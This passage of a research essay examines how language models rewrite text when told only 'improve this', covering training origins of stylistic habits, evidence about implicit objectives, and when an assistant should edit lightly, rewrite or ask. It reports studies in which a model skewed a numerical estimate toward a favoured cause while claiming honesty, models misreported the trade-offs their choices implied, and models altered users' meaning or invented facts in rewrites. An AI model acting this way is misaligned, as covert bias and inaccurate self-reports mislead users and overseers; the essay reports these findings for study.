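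This is evidence that the direction comes from some kind of training rather than plain imitation of human prose. But commercial detectors are built to catch chatbots, so they will be worse at spotting base models. A model may also continue a story differently from how it would revise one.

Mahapatra (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*. He counted 24 features, such as headers and the phrase "delve into", in four pairs of models and found no significant difference between the base and finished versions. He argues that because people mostly ask chatbots for explanations, the models imitate explanatory documents, which have more headers and lists than human writing in general.

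The results are less clear than that conclusion suggests. The features' average frequency, relative to human text, rose in three of the four pairs, and in one it rose from 8 to 105 times the human level. A few features vary so much that even this jump wasn't significant (*p* = 0.26), which means the test would probably have missed a large effect.

Post-training can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four dashes in about 8,200 words, and the post-trained version used none. OpenAI's training apparently pushed the rate up to 14 per thousand words. Four dashes is very little evidence, but the contrast suggests that models can share a general direction without sharing every habit.

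Other studies separate preference training from the fine-tuning on ideal answers that usually comes before it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of words a model might use next when writing stories.

| Model | Narrowing from fine-tuning | Narrowing from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Neither stage is always the main cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can widen a model's output as well as narrow it, depending on the model and the data. It also cites evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that are already likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Preference training would then strengthen a tendency that began with imitation. These studies measure variety, though, so they don't show in which direction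 a model's writing shifts as it becomes less varied.

Some habits can be traced to particular examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model was imitating material that developers chose. Habits could also pass between companies if developers train on one another's outputs. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that even recent base models may have learned from chatbot text, which would make them a less clean baseline.

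The published training stages may not be the ones that matter most in commercial chatbots. *Not X, but When* (2026) tracked a construction that chatbots overuse in Mandarin across 12 open checkpoints. The construction appeared in their answers at most 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, close to the human rate of 0.94. In answers from models available through companies' online services, it appeared between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters.

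None of these studies tested how a base model revises text. A base model doesn't follow instructions, but a researcher could give it a document with a first draft followed by the heading "Revised version" and let it continue the text. If its revisions already had fewer pronouns and more adjectives than the drafts, imitation of ordinary text could explain much of the direction. If they didn't, post-training would be the more likely source.

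### The same request with different aims

To test whether models infer what the requester wants, a researcher could send the same complaint email with the same "improve this" many times, changing only a sentence about the sender. In one version the sender wants a refund within a week, in another they want to stay on good terms with the shop, and in a third they want a record for a later dispute. The edits should make the email firmer, warmer and more detailed respectively if the model is inferring the sender's goal, and should be much the same each time if it is applying a fixed habit.

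No published study appears to have run exactly this test on rewriting. Tsirtsis and colleagues came close, but they gave a conservative outlook to the model, Gemma, rather than to the user, so their result shows only that context can redirect the edits. In their main tests, many posts changed sides, which is evidence against the idea that the model is guessing what the user wants, because hardly anyone who asks for a better post wants it to change sides.

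The nearest evidence about people's aims comes from the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed. Before using the chatbots, participants said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, but these answers barely predicted which measurable features of a text they would reward. Requests about length were better predictors, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones. An experiment with different senders should therefore give each one a concrete aim, such as a refund within a week, because a general wish for "clarity" may not show what the person wants on the page.

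## What rewrites can and cannot show about a model's objectives

A model that makes hundreds of different emails more polite may seem to be aiming at politeness. Politeness would then be called an implicit objective, which is a standard that a model's behaviour appears to serve although nobody stated it in the prompt. The term can refer to three claims of increasing strength, and rewrites are good evidence only for the weakest.

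### Three meanings of "implicit objective"

The pattern claim is only that the model's edits tend in a direction the prompt didn't specify, such as more politeness across many texts. The representation claim is that something inside the model stands for politeness and causes the edits. The pursuit claim is that the model would give up something else, such as a useful fact it would otherwise have kept, to make a text more polite.

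A script that deletes the word "very" satisfies only the pattern claim. It has no measure of length and would never drop a sentence to make a text shorter. But it shortens every text that contains the word, so someone who saw only the results might think it was aiming at brevity. A spelling checker does act on a stored standard, because it compares each word with a list, but it doesn't sacrifice anything to get the spelling right.

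*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can usually guess an animal's drives, such as hunger, and work out its beliefs from what it does. This is harder with a language model because its drives and beliefs are both uncertain. A polite rewrite could reflect the model's own preference for politeness or its guess about what the sender wants.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no test of a model's behaviour or internals measures goal-directedness objectively, and that a test shows only how well a formal description fits the system. The three claims are still worth separating because they make different predictions. For example, only the pursuit claim predicts that a model will keep adding courtesies when they displace facts.

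### The argument from rewrites to objectives

The usual argument has four premises:

1. The request left the direction open.
2. The change was consistent.
3. The text and its context did not suggest the change.
4. The measure did not create the change.

It concludes that the model has an implicit objective. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

"Improve this" may be a more specific request than it looks, because people who ask for a better email may usually want a more courteous one. Models do seem to attach some default meaning to requests for quality. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models wrote essays and other texts for an imaginary competition. Stressing the need to do well made the essays about 17 words longer and added about 10 rare words per thousand, though nobody had asked for either. Prompts that don't mention quality can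 test whether the meaning of "better" explains such changes. When Abdulhai and colleagues used the instruction to "rewrite" an essay at a similar length, models also added adjectives and removed pronouns, so the meaning of "better" can't be the whole explanation.

A change can also be consistent only because the original texts were alike. If every email starts out blunt, a model that writes everything with moderate politeness will make all of them more polite. The wording of the prompt can also produce a consistent change. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' default choices about economic trade-offs depended on how the options were presented. Researchers can check for both effects by using varied texts and several prompt wordings.

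The context may have suggested the change, and this is harder to rule out. A model might make a complaint more courteous because the recipient can refuse a refund. Researchers can't remove this kind of context, but they can hold it fixed and vary one detail that shouldn't matter. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did this with requests for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and the researchers varied which side. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that benefited the good cause.

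In one example, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly claiming to be honest. Researchers could test editing the same way, by asking a model to improve two copies of a product review that differ only in the brand and checking whether it praises one company more warmly. Betley and colleagues caution that inferring values from behaviour can attribute the wrong values to a model, and they don't assume that a model pursues the same values in other settings.

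Finally, the shift may come from the measure, as it would if the classifiers of social media posts had scored cheerfulness as support. Researchers can check this by scoring human edits of similar size with the same measure. If those scores shift just as far, either the measure or ordinary editing is enough to explain the result.

If all four premises hold, the pattern comes from the model, but the premises don't establish how the model produces it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely makes an action look sensible and the reason the person acted on. A model might add "thank you" to an email because it aims to be polite, or because it has a habit of ending emails that way. To tell these apart, researchers need evidence that the supposed objective causes the behaviour.

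### What a forced choice adds

A rewrite can be more polite, clearer and better spelled at once, so it doesn't show which of these the model would keep if it had to choose. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied such choices on a large scale to test model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

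The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and randomly sampled 150,000 pairs. They had models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 requests and analysed a varied subset of about 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then matched each real answer to a point on that scale. The disagreement score for a request *x* was

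*D*(*x*) = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2),

where SD is the standard deviation across models. If six models score 5 on a value and six score 2, the SD is 1.5, which was the researchers' threshold for high disagreement.

On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most diverged substantially. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued for fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Overall, Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others, OpenAI models favoured efficiency, and Gemini and Grok favoured emotional depth.

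Disagreement also helped locate problems in OpenAI's specification. Three model judges, which agreed only moderately with one another, checked answers from five OpenAI models against it. All five answers failed, or were too unclear to pass, on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some failures came from conflicting principles, such as assuming good intentions and withholding risky information. But at least one answer passed in about 95% of the high-disagreement cases, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a specification is contradictory.

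A forced choice can therefore provide evidence about priorities that a rewrite can't. In the weighted sum from the complaint example, it shows whether a gain in politeness outweighs a loss of force. But a model forced to choose will pick something even if it has no settled preference. Zhang and colleagues say in their summary that the models often seemed to take arbitrary positions. Many of the requests also pushed towards one value, so the answers partly reflect how readily a model goes along with a user. Rewrites have the advantage that the researcher doesn't choose which qualities compete.

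### When preferences don't carry over

Most forced choices don't require a model to give anything up. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to do the task they picked. When offered a shorter or a longer version of the same job, they generally chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors, even when the two kinds of work had matched output lengths. These choices are better evidence than stated preferences, but picking the shorter job still doesn't require a model to give up anything obvious.

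Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it writes. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome the model had been offered preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

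The models were capable of writing better, since texts written with a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with texts written from the same prompt without it. The stated outcome also affected their writing, because texts written for harmful outcomes won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no outcome. So a model can choose consistently between outcomes without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. The study didn't test preferences about qualities of writing, though, so a preference for politeness could work differently.

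Other results are mixed. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered eight models trade-offs of increasing intensity, involving factors such as shutdown and restrictions on their abilities. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and trade-off showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models earned more for themselves in games than preferences estimated from choice tasks predicted. But an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

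### Looking inside the model

Showing that a model represents an objective requires evidence from inside the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identified components in code-writing models that encode the next step of a task, such as part of a sorting program. That encoding could trigger the same step in a different programming language, so it isn't tied to particular words. But the prompt had supplied the overall goal, whereas "make it better" leaves much of the goal unstated.

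In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a more general signal of whether a model is on the right track. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 300 scripted conversations about a guessing game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. Eventually the player works out the criterion and gets every later paragraph right on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns, so Qwen processed the games without playing them.

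As a model reads, it computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers, called activations. The researchers took the first paragraph after the player had worked out the criterion and split it at the point where the text satisfied it. With **h** for the activations at one layer, the value axis is

**v** = average over conversations of (mean **h** after that point − mean **h** before it).

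If the criterion is a dash and the paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the calculation compares the words after the dash with those before it. The words after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so the direction might partly encode position, but position alone is unlikely to explain the results in mathematics and code.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of **v** to Qwen's activations while it worked. Pushing towards high value made Qwen more likely to say that its answer to a maths problem would be correct, and less likely to change its approach midway. Pushing the other way made it reconsider more often and write longer programs with rambling comments.

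The axis seems to track confidence more than liking. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest reading on the axis in 36.2% of tests, up from 21%. But raising an option's value on the axis in the user's message didn't make Qwen choose it more often. Raising its value along a second direction did increase the rate, from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers had found this direction by comparing whole paragraphs from before and after the first +1, and they think it represents how good something is. It may be more useful than the axis for studying implicit objectives, although this test covered only ten words.

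Neither direction shows what standard a model applies to an open request. The guessing game has a correct answer and feedback that confirms when the player has found it, while "make it better" has no hidden criterion and no score. A high reading during a rewrite would suggest that the model was confident in its edit, but not show whether it was aiming for politeness, brevity or a familiar style. Real chatbot prompts with the lowest readings were more often open-ended than those with the highest (72% against 54%). If open requests to improve code also give low readings, that might be one reason the programs grow, but nobody has tested this.

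Researchers could use the second direction to test for a specific standard, such as politeness. They would give the model a complaint email with the prompt "improve this", insert either a polite or a forceful rewrite as its reply, and compare the two readings. If the model represents politeness as better, the polite rewrite should have the higher reading across many emails, and the order should reverse when the prompt asks for more force. Changing the reading should also change how polite the model's own rewrites are.

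### A better probe

A stronger experiment on rewriting would start with matched texts. Suppose researchers collect 100 complaint emails and write a blunt and a courteous version of each, with the same facts. Readers rate politeness from 0 to 10, and the blunt versions average 3 while the courteous ones average 8. New readers should rate the emails again before any editing, because texts chosen for extreme ratings tend to get less extreme ratings the second time.

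A model then edits each email under four instructions: "improve this", "make it better", "revise this" and "rewrite this". Each instruction also allows the model to return the email unchanged. Professional editors get the same emails and instructions, but no editor sees both versions of the same complaint. The results in the table are invented.

| Who edits | Blunt version, from 3 to | Courteous version, from 8 to | Level that edits move towards |
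|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.6 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Human editors | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.75 |

The last column comes from the straight-line method that Perez and colleagues used for chains of revisions. For the model, final = 6.0 + 0.2 × initial, so a score of 6.0 / 0.8 = 7.5 would stay the same. The model makes blunt emails more polite and courteous ones slightly less so, which suggests a preferred level of politeness. If it had moved the courteous emails from 8 to 9.5, it would seem to favour more politeness whatever the starting point. The human editors move the scores in the same directions, so the model differs from ordinary editing only in the size of its changes and its somewhat higher preferred level.

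The next stage tests whether the model will stay polite when doing so could lose the refund. The prompt explains that the shop refunds only complaints that give the order number, purchase date, delivery date and fault. An 80-word limit leaves room for all four facts as well as greetings and thanks, but a 30-word limit leaves little room for both. If the model drops the thanks to keep the facts, its politeness was a default that it followed only when the refund wasn't at risk. If it keeps the thanks and leaves out two facts, it has given up the refund to be polite. A control prompt should ask the model to include all four facts in 30 words, to check that it can.

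Researchers can also estimate an exchange rate, much as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) worked out from models' travel choices how much they would pay for particular features. Here the model would choose between two finished emails, one more polite by Δ*p* points and the other with Δ*f* more facts:

log-odds of choosing the polite email = *a*Δ*p* − *b*Δ*f*.

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 1.2, the model gives up half a fact for each point of politeness. Asking the model to state this trade-off would be less reliable. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that models often misreport the trade-offs that their decisions imply. The travel study also found that mentioning a business traveller or a student shifted the estimates, so the description of the sender should stay the same throughout.

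| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Politeness shifts the same way under all four instructions, and further than with human editors | The direction depends on the instruction, or the model returns most emails unchanged |
| Representation | An internal reading favours the polite version, and changing the reading changes the edits | The reading doesn't differ between versions, or changing it has no effect on politeness |
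| Pursuit | The model drops required facts to stay polite, both when it writes and when it chooses | Politeness disappears once it competes with the facts |

If the model's rewrites shifted in the same way as the human editors', that would still be a pattern, but it could reflect a shared convention about complaints. The model might also favour the polite email when choosing between finished versions, yet keep the facts when writing its own. Zhou and Ackerman's results make this difference plausible, and it would be evidence against the model pursuing an objective.

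## When an assistant should edit lightly, edit freely or ask

An assistant that receives the email complaining about the desk with only the words "improve this" can make the smallest useful edit, rewrite the email freely to suit the customer's likely goal, ask what the customer wants, or offer a few labelled versions.

### Four replies to the complaint

A light edit might look like this:

> I ordered a desk on 3 March. It arrived on 2 April with a cracked top. I have emailed you twice and nobody has answered. I want my money back, and I won't be buying from you again.
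>
> I only took out "This is pathetic". If you have an order number, it would help to add it.

If the assistant only deletes a three-word insult from a customer's message to a shop, the customer can check the edit in seconds. Mistakes also tend to do less harm, because a customer who finds the edit too light can ask for more, while someone who gets back a thorough rewrite may not notice what has been lost. Light editing suits text that already does its job. Correcting the commas won't rescue a cover letter that spends four paragraphs on the applicant's childhood before it mentions the job, because nobody will read that far. Even the smallest useful edit needs a standard, since deleting the insult helps only if the customer would rather not show the shop how angry they are.

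A free rewrite goes much further:

> Dear customer service team,
>
> I ordered a desk on 3 March, and it arrived on 2 April with a cracked top. I have emailed you about it twice and had no reply. Please refund the full price within 14 days and arrange to collect the desk. Otherwise, I will ask my card provider to reverse the payment.

In the original email, the customer wrote "I want my money back", and this version probably has a better chance of getting the refund. People who write in a second language, or who paste in rough notes for a progress report, often want this much help and don't mind losing their wording. But the assistant has guessed that the customer paid by card, still has the desk and is willing to dispute the payment. Free rewriting is even worse for a eulogy or a witness statement, where it matters whose words they are.

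The assistant could ask a question instead:

> Do you mainly want the refund, or do you also want to tell them how badly they've handled this?

Asking for clarification is most useful when a wrong guess could do serious damage, as with a resignation letter whose writer may later want to return. It annoys someone who wants a two-line message to a colleague tidied up. It also doesn't help if the writer has no particular standard in mind and hopes the assistant will find one.

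Finally, the assistant could offer labelled versions:

> If you mostly want the money, you could send this: The desk I ordered on 3 March arrived with a cracked top, and nobody has answered my two emails. Please refund me by 30 April.
>
> If you also want an apology, you could send this: The desk I ordered on 3 March arrived on 2 April with a cracked top. I have emailed you twice and nobody has answered. I would like a full refund and an apology for being ignored.

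Offering two versions can help because people often recognise the one they want even when they can't describe it. But few people would read a 20-page report twice to choose between versions. The assistant also chooses what to offer, so a customer who wants a detailed record for a later dispute may find that neither version has enough detail.

### What a question costs

Time is one way to choose between these policies. Suppose that reading a draft takes *r* seconds, that reading and answering a question takes *q* seconds, and that the assistant's first guess would be wrong with probability *p*. Asking always costs *q*. Guessing costs nothing extra if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the user has read a useless draft and still has to explain what they wanted, which takes about as long as answering the question would have. Asking therefore saves time on average only if

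*p*(*r* + *q*) > *q*, or *p* > *q* / (*r* + *q*).

The table assumes that a question takes 20 seconds and that the user reads 240 words a minute.

| Length of text | Time to read a draft | Asking saves time if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 12.5 seconds | 62% |
| 500 words | 125 seconds | 14% |
| 3,000 words | 750 seconds | 2.6% |

When an assistant offers two versions, the user has an extra draft to read. For a 50-word email, that takes 12.5 seconds, less than a question takes. At that length, if one of the two versions is sure to suit the user, offering both is better than asking, and it is better than a single guess when the chance of guessing wrong is above 38%. For a 500-word text, the extra draft takes more than two minutes to read, so asking is better.

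The 20 seconds is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out some important factors. Asking helps less when the user doesn't know the answer, and more when a wrong edit could do harm before anyone notices, for example by adding a threat that a customer sends without meaning to make it. The calculation also assumes that the model will recover once the user corrects a wrong guess, and there is evidence that models often don't.

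### When a model guesses too early

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what models do when a request arrives in pieces. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, and split each one into short facts. GPT-4o mini, playing the user, then revealed at most one fact per message to the model under test. The researchers ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models.

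One example opens with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will get three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

Models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction in the first message and 65% when it arrived in pieces. (That is a relative drop of 28%, but the abstract gives 39% and one chart 35%, presumably because they average the results differently.) Scores fell for every model, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in two-turn conversations. The models' best attempts at a task got only slightly worse. The main change was a much wider gap between their best and worst attempts, so a model that could solve a problem often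 failed to.

Laban and colleagues attribute this to the models writing overly long replies, offering finished solutions too soon, filling in missing details with wrong assumptions, and then relying too heavily on their own earlier answers. Similarly, if the customer with the complaint replies to the free rewrite with "I paid by bank transfer", the assistant may correct the payment method but keep the 14-day deadline, which it also made up. The customer may do better to start a new chat and put everything in one message.

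The simulated users were unusually cooperative, always ending up supplying everything the model needed, so the researchers expect real conversations to go worse. But their tasks had standards of success set before the conversation began. Someone editing an email may work out what they want by reacting to a draft, which makes an early guess more useful than it is for a snowball problem. Newer models may also recover better.

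The experiment gives only indirect evidence about how readily models ask questions. In preliminary runs, the models often asked about a specific missing fact without being told that the request was incomplete, but they also tended to answer before they had enough information. No people played the assistant, so the results can't show whether a person would have asked more often. The older models that Wildenburg and colleagues tested mostly treated an underspecified sentence as complete, which would leave them little reason to ask.

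Preference training may make models less likely to ask questions. A rater comparing a question with a finished edit can use the edit immediately, but never sees the better edit that answering the question might have produced. Developers could have raters judge whole conversations instead. Laban and colleagues urge developers to work on models' reliability over several turns as well as their ability. Training a model simply to ask more often would make it question people who only want a typo fixed.

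### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, Anthropic, 21 January 2026) asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one may be too literal. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of their essay "likely doesn't want radical changes", so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal.

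The essay example is slightly easier than an open request because the user specifies the quality to improve, "flow". A person who writes "improve this essay" may well want help with the content too. A more useful example here is one of Anthropic's coding examples, in which Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, but not necessarily fix them. For the complaint, the equivalent is to mention the missing order number and leave the rest of the email alone.

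Anthropic also wants Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". This presumably means cases where no interpretation stands out, since Claude is supposed to look for the most plausible one. Taken strictly, the phrase would cover nearly every open request.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) took a similar approach. When a user's intent was unclear, it told models to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if they could, state their assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. It also told them to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. For the complaint, this suggests editing cautiously and adding a sentence to explain the assumption behind the edit. The *Model Spec* also told models to keep side effects small, but its examples were actions such as sending emails and deleting files. The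 rule extends naturally to the wording of a rewrite, though the examples don't settle how much text an editor may change.

OpenAI has since revised and reorganised the Spec, publishing the new version on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. In a passage of the new text that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI objects both to models that follow instructions only literally and to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

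The same passage uses an angry email as its example. The model can mention that the sender might regret the email later, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the sender has already made. By this standard, an assistant can warn the customer that "This is pathetic" might backfire, but deleting the sentence without saying so would be harder to justify. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives another example, in which a model comparing job offers may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it.

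Anthropic and OpenAI agree that a model should work out the purpose of a request and leave the decision to the person who made it. Anthropic gives more direct guidance on how much to edit, while OpenAI puts more weight on stating assumptions. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

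### Whose standard should win

The customer, the shop's staff and the developer may each prefer a different email. The customer may want to keep the word "pathetic", while the staff would like a short, civil email with an order number. The developer may have trained the model on ratings from people who liked long, formal answers.

An assistant should usually follow the writer's standard, because the writer signs the email and lives with the consequences. Making the email easy for the reader matters mainly because it helps the writer. For example, a shop can't refund an order that its staff can't find. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow and people whose interests it should take into account, and the shop's staff would be in the second group. That is a good reason to avoid false accusations in the email, but not to spare the shop a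 justified complaint.

Some texts exist for the reader's sake. If a pharmacist writes charming but confusing dosage instructions, patients' safety matters more than the pharmacist's voice. The assistant should still tell the pharmacist what it changed, because simplifying a sentence may make it wrong.

"The developer" can mean the company that trained the model or a company that builds a product with it. An insurer might give its staff an editing tool that enforces a house style, and that style would reasonably take priority over an employee's taste. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Anthropic uses a similar order but doesn't treat it as a strict hierarchy, and users keep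 some protections that operators (the businesses that build on Claude) can't override.

Unlike a house style, a habit left over from training was never given as an instruction. If a model adds jargon to emails because raters mildly liked it, the customer has no reason to defer to that habit. OpenAI's 2025 Spec bars its models from pursuing goals that their instructions don't entail. Rewrites alone can't establish that a model has such a goal, but the customer can object to the jargon either way.

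OpenAI has tried to keep some of its own preferences out of its models' behaviour. In March 2026, it argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In October, it dropped most of its detailed style rules. According to Infobae, its reason was that style should adapt to each user's preferences, language and culture.

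Dropping the written style rules doesn't remove a model's habits. When a new user types "improve this", the model will probably fall back on whatever style its training favoured. The 2025 version had defended written defaults because they make a model's behaviour more predictable. Without them, outsiders also have less to compare a model's edits with.

### Naming the quality and protecting the content

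The customer can avoid much of this guesswork with a fuller request:

> Make this more polite without making it longer. Keep both dates, the cracked top, the two unanswered emails and the request for a refund. Don't add any facts, deadlines or threats.

A good reply might be:

> I ordered a desk on 3 March. It arrived on 2 April with a cracked top. I have emailed you twice but haven't had a reply. Please could you refund me?

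This version has 31 words, ten fewer than the original, and keeps every fact on the list. It drops the customer's vow never to buy from the shop again, which the request didn't require it to keep.

The evidence that such wording works is mixed. Wu and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They instructed the model to preserve every claim, method and number in the abstracts, and a model judge found no loss of technical accuracy. But they didn't compare this with a run that lacked the instruction, so the facts might have survived anyway.

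Other results are less encouraging. Chang and colleagues told models to change only the named qualities, but the models still often made other changes. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked models to keep the user's voice and meaning, yet the models reversed the position of many posts. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, models sometimes changed an argument.

Specific facts are probably easier to protect than "voice" or "meaning", because it's easy to check whether a date is still in the email. Models miss more requirements as prompts get longer, but they should be able to follow a list of five facts. Researchers could test this by having a model edit the same 100 complaints twice, once with "make this politer" and once with a list of protected facts added, then counting the facts it lost or invented each time. In the meantime, the customer can check the edited email against the list before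 sending it.
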